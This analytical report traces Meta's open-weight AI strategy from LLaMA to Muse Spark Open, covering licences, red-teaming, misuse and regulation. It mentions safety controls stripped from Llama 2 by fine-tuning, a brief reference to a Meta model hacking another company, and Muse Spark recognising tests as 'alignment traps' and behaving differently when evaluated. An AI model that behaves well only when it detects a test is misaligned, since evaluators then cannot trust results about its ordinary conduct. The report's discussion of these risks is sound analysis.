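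Meta's executives discussed in weekly calls whether to release the next model, Llama 2, widely. LeCun and Pineau were in favor, on LeCun's usual argument that outsiders would improve it faster. Others asked how Meta could later charge for something customers were used to getting for free, and what the legal consequences would be if someone used the model for a hacking spree.

The legal worry was the same one raised in January. The worry about revenue was newer. It didn't quite fit with Zuckerberg's point to investors in April that Meta had no cloud service to protect, because his colleagues were thinking about a business Meta might want later.

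Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, recalled that Zuckerberg spoke to "everybody who was either for, anti, or in the middle". By midsummer Zuckerberg had made up his mind. "He said, 'Okay, we're just going to do it,'" LeCun told Goldman. Zuckerberg controlled about 61% of Meta's voting shares, so nobody could overrule him. These recollections come from people who got the result they wanted and spoke more than a year later, when Llama was a success. Goldman names none of the executives who had doubts, so their case may have been stronger than it sounds.

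In a June interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, which The Decoder's *Meta is a leader in open-source AI* summarises, Zuckerberg said that companies generally respected LLaMA's noncommercial licence. The licence was therefore keeping reputable businesses away from the model, but after the leak in March it could not stop criminals from downloading the weights. That was a good reason to relax the terms for LLaMA, whose weights Meta could not get back, but a weaker reason to publish Llama 2, which had not leaked and which Meta could still have withheld.

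Zuckerberg told Fridman that Meta would need to rethink its position on openness if AI approached superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Meta had not decided what it would do in that case, and he thought there was a good chance that superintelligence was far off. Until then, he thought openness was the best way to get outside feedback on safety. Two years later, when setting out Meta's plans for superintelligence, he wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", as Fortune (2025) reported.

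Clegg made a similar argument on the BBC the day after Llama 2 came out, saying that many warnings of existential threats "relate to models that don't currently exist", according to Fortune (2023). That was true, but it did not answer the senators' sixth question. Neither he nor Zuckerberg gave a test that Meta or anyone else could use to recognise a model it should not release.

### The release and licence of Llama 2

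Meta (2023) released Llama 2 on 18 July, free for research and commercial use. It published the weights of both the raw models and versions fine-tuned for conversation. Microsoft was its "preferred partner" and offered the model to its cloud customers, although it had invested at least $10 billion in OpenAI, as Confino noted in *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source* (2023). Meta now also defended openness on safety grounds, writing "We believe it's safer" because many developers could test the models and find problems quickly.

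| | LLaMA, February 2023 | Llama 2, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could get the weights | Researchers whom Meta approved | Almost anyone who accepted the licence |
| Commercial use | Forbidden | Allowed, except for the largest companies |
| Safety training | None in the raw models | In the chat versions |
| Training data | Sources listed | Datasets not disclosed |

Meta reported far more safety work for Llama 2 than it had for LLaMA. *Llama 2* (2023) describes red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the weaknesses. More than 350 people took part, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and civil rights. Over several rounds, successful attacks on the 7-billion-parameter chat model fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per tester per hour. The team also tested whether the models could help someone make weapons, and wrote that the findings "were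 marginal and were mitigated", but gave no figures.

These tests measured the chat models as Meta had trained them, so they could not show how a model would behave after someone altered it. Meta had also published the raw models, and the researchers warned that people using those needed to be "particularly cautious". In an automatic test, 24.6% of the largest raw model's outputs were toxic, compared with 0.01% for its chat version. The safety training protected ordinary users and honest businesses well but did much less to stop a determined criminal.

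Meta also relied on its licence, the *Llama 2 Community License Agreement*, which includes a policy that forbids using the model for violence, malware, fraud, disinformation, spam and military purposes, among many other things. The licence also partly addresses the executives' fear of lawsuits. Meta supplies the model "as is", disclaims liability for damages, and requires users to cover its costs if their use leads someone else to sue. These terms work with an identifiable company that can pay, but they are little use when the culprit is anonymous, and a victim of fraud has never agreed to them.

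Two clauses protected Meta's business. One barred users from using Llama 2 or its output to improve any other large language model. The other required any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission, which Meta could refuse at its discretion. In *Meta's new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print* (2023), Robison noted that the second clause seemed to cover Snapchat, TikTok and WeChat. An analyst at the research firm Gartner told her that Meta seemed to want the model widely used, but not by large competitors.

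The 700 million limit applied to a company's users in the calendar month before Llama 2 came out, so a start-up that later grew past it would not have lost its rights. Meta was excluding companies that were already very large, and almost every other business could use the model for free.

### The dispute over "open source"

Meta called Llama 2 open source, but the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition, disagreed. The definition bars a licence from discriminating against people or groups, or against fields of activity. In *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, the organisation explained that the user limit broke the first of these rules and the list of forbidden uses broke the second. It did not question Meta's wish to hold back competitors, only its use of the term "open source". EleutherAI, which had released open models of its own, welcomed the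 licence as Meta's most permissive yet but accused the company of spreading "misinformation" about it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMa 2 is not open source, says open source watchdog*.

Meta kept using the term "open source". A year later, the initiative complained in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* that the Llama 3 models didn't qualify either. Clegg told Goldman that only a handful of scientific and low-performing models would fit such a definition, and that "no one has copyright IP ownership over these two English words".

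Nobody owns the term "open source", but it already had a settled meaning in software, and Meta was benefiting from the goodwill attached to it. The Open Source Initiative was right about the name, but that has little bearing on safety. A safety advocate might have wanted Meta to tighten some of the restrictions the initiative objected to, such as the ban on using Llama 2 to operate critical infrastructure. A licence that met the initiative's definition would have allowed more uses, including dangerous ones.

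### Harris and Zuckerberg in the Senate

On 13 September, Zuckerberg, Elon Musk, Bill Gates and other technology leaders met senators behind closed doors (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023). Tristan Harris also attended. He co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that criticises technology's effects on society. According to the Press Herald, Harris told the meeting that his team had cheaply stripped the safety controls from Llama 2 within hours, and that the model had then given instructions for developing a biological weapon. Zuckerberg replied that anyone could find that information on the internet.

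Accounts of the meeting are second-hand and differ on how the exchange went. Benzinga's *Zuckerberg's Takedown Of Meta AI Bioweapon Access Claims* reported that Zuckerberg's answer made people laugh, while one senator remembered Harris's claim as one of the few moments that caught the room's attention.

Harris and Zuckerberg's underlying disagreement was about marginal risk. Harris had good evidence that Meta's safeguards could be removed easily. To show that Llama 2 made an attack more likely, he would also have needed to show that its instructions were accurate and more helpful than an ordinary search. There was reason to doubt their accuracy, because Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had told Congress that even his company's best models could not yet give such instructions reliably, and those models were considerably stronger than Llama 2. But Zuckerberg's answer was also incomplete.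 Public information can be scattered among many sources, some of them wrong, and a model that gathered it correctly would save an attacker a lot of work. His answer would also get weaker as models improved.

### Evidence of misuse by 2026

Goldman mentions a November 2024 Reuters report that China's army had built military applications on an early version of Llama. Meta's policy for Llama 2 prohibits military use, but Meta has no practical way to enforce this against a foreign army. The report does not establish how much the army gained by using Llama instead of another model.

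On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published a warning called *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. The agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. Attackers were using software, originally designed to test a client's defences, that lets an AI model carry out much of an attack by itself. The agency said attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, largely because this software was widely available together with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", which sell unauthorised access to models that run on their makers' computers.

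The agency also said that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that the tools gave them no capability a typical attacker would otherwise lack. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The marginal risk here would be close to zero if it covered only new kinds of attack, but it also depends on how much effort an attack takes. The agency warned that attackers can now find in minutes a forgotten key (a credential that opens a system) that might once have gone unnoticed for years. An organisation with poor security used to have a fair chance that nobody would bother to look. This is closer to what Ladish and the senators had predicted, which was mostly more of the familiar crimes, than to Prakash's confidence that criminals had cheaper tools.

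The warning is much weaker evidence against Meta in particular. Martin names several of the attack programs but none of the models behind them, and the agency did not separate attacks that used open models from those that used resold access to closed ones. Without open models, some of these attackers would have gone to a reseller and others might have given up. Nobody has published figures on how many would have done each. The maker of a closed model can at least cut off a reseller once it finds one.

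## Competition, regulation and Meta's changes of course, 2024 to 2026

For about a year after Llama 2, LeCun's prediction that the open platform would win looked plausible. On 23 July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters, and Zuckerberg published an essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He wrote that Llama 2 had only matched an older generation of models, that Llama 3 could compete with the best, and that he expected Llama models to be the most advanced in the industry from 2025.

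In the essay, Zuckerberg repeated his 2023 point to investors that giving Llama away did not undercut Meta's revenue, because "selling access to AI models isn't our business model". He also complained that Apple's rules had constrained Meta's phone apps for years, and said he didn't want to depend on another company's closed AI. Some people worried that open models would help China. He replied that a model fits on a thumb drive and that America's adversaries are good at espionage, so closing models would mostly deprive start-ups and universities of them. His reply assumes that theft is close to certain, which is also a reason to improve security.

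### Llama's users and Meta's revenue

With Llama 3.1, Meta loosened the licence to let developers use Llama's output to improve other language models, provided that the new model had "Llama" in its name. In March 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Llama had passed a billion downloads. The number of users was smaller, because one company's servers may download the same files many times, but developers clearly wanted the model. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek used Llama as the base for two of the smaller models it published alongside its R1 model in January 2025.

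Court documents revealed more about Meta's business than the essay had. In Kadrey v. Meta, a group of authors sued the company over its use of their books as training data. TechCrunch reported in March 2025 that, according to a newly unredacted filing in the case, Meta, which was not itself selling access to Llama, received a share of the revenue that some companies earned by hosting it for customers.

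In other documents from the case, which TechCrunch covered that April, Meta forecast that generative AI would bring in $2 billion to $3 billion in revenue in 2025 and $460 billion to $1.4 trillion in 2035. Even the low forecast for 2035 was nearly three times Meta's entire 2024 revenue of about $165 billion. It isn't clear what Meta counted as generative AI revenue, which might include advertising that AI helped to sell. But a company with such expectations has a lot to lose by giving away its best model, and some of Meta's executives had raised that worry before Llama 2.

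### Llama 4 and the Chinese lead

Zuckerberg's forecast for 2025 soon proved wrong. Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, that April. *Life After Llama* recounts that critics alleged the models' training data had contained benchmark answers, which can let a model score well even if it can do little else. Fortune (2026) reported that a Meta AI executive at the time called the claim "simply not true".

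A second complaint was that the version of Maverick Meta submitted to LMArena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two answers, was not the one it had published. The submitted version was tuned for conversation and came second. The published version came 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to TechCrunch. Because the weights were open, anyone could run the published model, which made the discrepancy easy to expose.

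Chinese companies took over the lead in open models. In October 2026, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) wrote in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one without two American releases that week, Beam from the start-up Reflection and Muse Spark Open from Meta. Lambert thought these releases had roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models, but he still placed Muse Spark Open behind GLM 5.3 and the three-month-old Kimi K3.

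Open models as a group also narrowed the gap with closed ones. The research group Epoch AI estimated in November 2024 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about a year. In October 2025 it put the average lag at about three months. The two estimates used different methods, so the gap may have narrowed by less than that.

LeCun was therefore right that open models would spread and keep improving, but he expected more than that. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*, noted that Llama gave Meta influence while rivals with closed models earned more of the revenue. The Google memo of 2023 had called Meta the one clear winner from open development. By 2026 that description fit its Chinese competitors better, and some of their progress came from methods and models that Meta had published.

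### The closed Muse Spark

After Llama 4, Meta rebuilt its AI organisation. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang as chief AI officer. The New York Times reported the next month that Wang and other leaders of the new Superintelligence Labs had discussed abandoning Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, and developing a closed model instead. Meta told the newspaper that its position on open source had not changed and that it would train a mix of open and closed models. Two weeks later Zuckerberg published his warning that Meta would have to be careful about what it released.

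| Date | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Open, under Meta's licence |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | Open, under Meta's licence |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Open, under the Apache 2.0 licence |
| September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed |
| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Closed |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Open, under a new Meta licence |

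Muse Spark, the new laboratory's first model, came out on 8 April 2026 without its weights. Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), but developers who had built on Llama were worried.

Wang gave a safety reason for keeping the model closed. He told Bloomberg that it had "triggered some high risk areas" early in training, particularly biological ones, according to telecomlive.in's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy*. Meta had not offered this kind of evidence in 2023, when Clegg dismissed many warnings as being about models that did not exist.

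The model often identified test scenarios as "alignment traps" and gave being evaluated as a reason to behave honestly, according to The Decoder. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test may behave worse in ordinary use. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) found signs that recognising a test had affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations. None of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or influenced the decision to launch.

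### The August essay and Muse Glimmer

Zuckerberg returned to openness on 10 August 2026 with a 6,500-word essay, *The Future Is for Everyone*. He objected to the idea that AI is so dangerous that the only safe course is "an extreme concentration of power" (Griffin and Wagner, 2026, *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*). LeCun had made much the same objection in 2023. The essay came at an awkward time, days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*).

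Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, the same day. Meta trained it by distillation, using the outputs of the larger Muse Spark. Glimmer's Apache 2.0 licence is a standard open-source licence that allows commercial use, so most of the old objections to Meta's use of the term "open source" do not apply to it. Meta also promised to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which Nolan described as its most advanced model on the market. It did so in October, after releasing two stronger models whose weights it kept closed.

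Zuckerberg also said that Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and check whether each release met them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). In 2023 he had settled the argument over Llama 2 himself. The board could now in principle stop a release, although Zuckerberg controls most of the votes that elect its members.

### Muse Spark Open and its licence

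Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model that has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion for any one token. This reduces the computation needed, but a user still has to store all the parameters. At one byte each, they take up 816 gigabytes, which fits in the roughly one terabyte of combined memory in two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers. In 2023 hobbyists had made LLaMA's smallest version fit on their own machines without Meta's help, but Meta and Apple did this work for Muse Spark Open.

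How Muse Spark Open compares with its rivals depends heavily on the task. Meta reported a score of 61.8 on JobBench, a test of AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves), about twice the 31.1 of the American open model Inkling. Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on the coding test Terminal-Bench 2.1, below Kimi K3's 85, but it beat every rival Meta listed at choosing and using software tools, as Riley (2026) reported in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*.

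The licence lets developers adapt the model and build it into their own software for free. They must display a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label and may not use the model for military purposes or critical infrastructure. Companies that sell access to the model need a separate agreement with Meta once their revenue passes a limit, which Riley gives as $20 million over 12 months and Lambert as $20 million a month.

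This limit applies to companies that make money by running the model for others, whereas the one in the Llama 2 licence kept out companies with more than 700 million users. Lambert said other developers of open models use such terms to negotiate a share of hosting revenue, as Meta was already doing with Llama. He also criticised the licence for covering the model's outputs, which leaves it unclear whether developers can safely use them to train other models. He doubted that Meta would pursue any but the worst violations.

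### What Meta tested

Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because other people would run it without the filters that surround Meta's own services. Lambert estimated that this training lowered the model's score on a widely used capability index by only about one point. Meta reported that the model met the release thresholds in its framework, and put detailed results in a model card, a document that accompanies the weights. The full evaluation report was not yet available when the model was released for download.

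Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, in the version from earlier in 2026, covers catastrophic risks from cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over AI. In 2023 the senators had asked whether Meta had a policy on when a model is too capable to release. By 2026 it had one, though Meta sets the thresholds and runs the tests itself.

The biological risks are the hardest part to assess. Muse Spark triggered warnings early in training, and six months after its launch Meta published the weights of an improved version. Meta may have removed the dangerous knowledge, or mainly trained the model to refuse requests for it. Outsiders can undo refusals much more easily than they can restore removed knowledge, and Harris's team said it had undone Llama 2's within hours. Meta did not say in its announcement which it had done, or whether its testers had tried to remove the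 safeguards by fine-tuning. It recommended adding further guardrails, but an attacker would leave them out.

### Why Muse Wonder stayed closed

Three days before releasing Muse Spark Open, Meta launched Muse Wonder, available through a paid interface and Meta's coding tool, Muse Code. Lambert ranked it behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks and level with OpenAI's and Google's leading models. Wang said Meta would generally not open its most powerful models "because of both safety and capabilities" (Constantin, 2026, *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*).

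"Capabilities" could mean that stronger models are more dangerous, or that Meta wants to keep its best technology to itself. The second reason seems to matter, since under Wang's rule a model can become eligible for release because Meta has built a better one. If safety were the only concern, Meta would withhold any model above a certain level of danger, however it compared with Meta's others. The safety framework may still block a release, but commercial advantage explains better than danger why the rule compares Meta's models with one another.

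Meta's incentives had also changed, because with Muse Wonder it was selling access to its best model.

Zuckerberg had told the Sources podcast in September that it was "quite dangerous" for laboratories to train more advanced models and not release them, as The Next Web reported in *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*. Constantin called this view close to the opposite of Wang's policy, which is a little harsh because customers can use Muse Wonder, though they can't download it. But paid access leaves Meta in control of the model, and Zuckerberg's main worry in the interview was a few laboratories controlling very capable AI.

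### Washington and the Chinese army

Newstead, Meta's chief legal officer, had warned that open release would attract regulators. The first big test was *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a report that President Biden's 2023 executive order required from the Commerce Department. It came out on 30 July 2024, a week after Zuckerberg's essay. The department judged open models by their marginal risk and found too little evidence either to justify restricting weights or to rule out restrictions later. It proposed that the government collect evidence, watch for agreed warning signs and be ready to act. The outcome suited Meta for the time being, as the company had defended open release in its submission to the department.

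Three months later, Reuters reported that researchers, some from an institute under the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early 13-billion-parameter version of Llama into ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence. Meta replied that any use of its models by China's army was unauthorised and broke its rules. Pineau, Meta's head of AI research, doubted that the tool was much good, because the researchers had fine-tuned it on only about 100,000 military dialogue records.

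Within days Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama, an exception to its ban on military use. Clegg argued that this would help the United States and its allies keep their lead. The Chinese army's interest in Llama had embarrassed Meta, but the company cited rivalry with China as a reason to support open American models.

Criticism continued in April 2025, when Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, told a Senate subcommittee led by Hawley that Llama had helped Chinese companies such as DeepSeek. Meta called her testimony "divorced from reality". But that July the Trump administration encouraged open-weight models in its AI Action Plan, arguing that they had geostrategic value because other countries might adopt them as standards.

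Zuckerberg used this argument in his 2026 essay. He opposed restricting foreign open models and wanted Washington to remove "the hurdles" facing American ones, including their disadvantage to Chinese developers in training data. Removing that disadvantage would help Meta, which authors have sued over its training data. Wang said that most of the world's AI would run on open models and that they should be American. He even welcomed the prospect of Chinese developers using Muse Spark Open, according to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026). Two years earlier, Meta had played down Chinese use of Llama.

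### The European exemption

Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act exempts developers of open models from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, though they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not apply to models that pose "systemic risk", meaning that they could do serious harm on a large scale. The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The total is commonly estimated as six calculations per parameter in use for each token of training text.

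- Llama 3.1's largest model: 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵
- Muse Spark Open: 6 × 42 billion parameters × 40 trillion tokens ≈ 10²⁵

Meta's largest open model of 2024 was therefore at nearly four times the threshold. Muse Spark Open would cross it if it was trained on about 40 trillion tokens, or fewer once its later training is included, but Meta did not give the token count in its announcement.

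The exemption matches Meta's split between open and closed models less closely than Constantin claimed. It does not depend on whether a developer is withholding a stronger model, and it requires an open licence. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 exclude licences that require a separate commercial agreement for particular uses. Muse Glimmer's licence should qualify, but Muse Spark Open's almost certainly does not, so the exemption is a weak explanation for why Meta opened the larger model.

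Meta refused to sign the code of practice that accompanies the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaking those rules. The rules also apply to closed models, so Meta would have faced most of them even if it had never released Llama.

### Regulators and Meta's political argument

Newstead was right that openness would bring political scrutiny. The Senate letter of 2023 was about LLaMA, and Llama's use in China gave Hawley another reason to criticize Meta. But the scrutiny did not lead to American limits on publishing weights, and by 2025 the federal government was promoting open weights. Openness helped Meta in Washington more than its lawyers had expected, mainly because China's open models had become so good.

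It also gave Zuckerberg a position in the 2026 dispute over whether the United States should have a national AI regulator. He opposed one because he thought it could easily come to serve the companies it was supposed to oversee. The risk is real, since large companies can afford lawyers and compliance staff that start-ups can't, and OpenAI's Altman had supported a new regulator as early as 2023. But the regulator would also oversee Meta. Without one, Meta and its board decide whether the company's next open model is safe enough to release.
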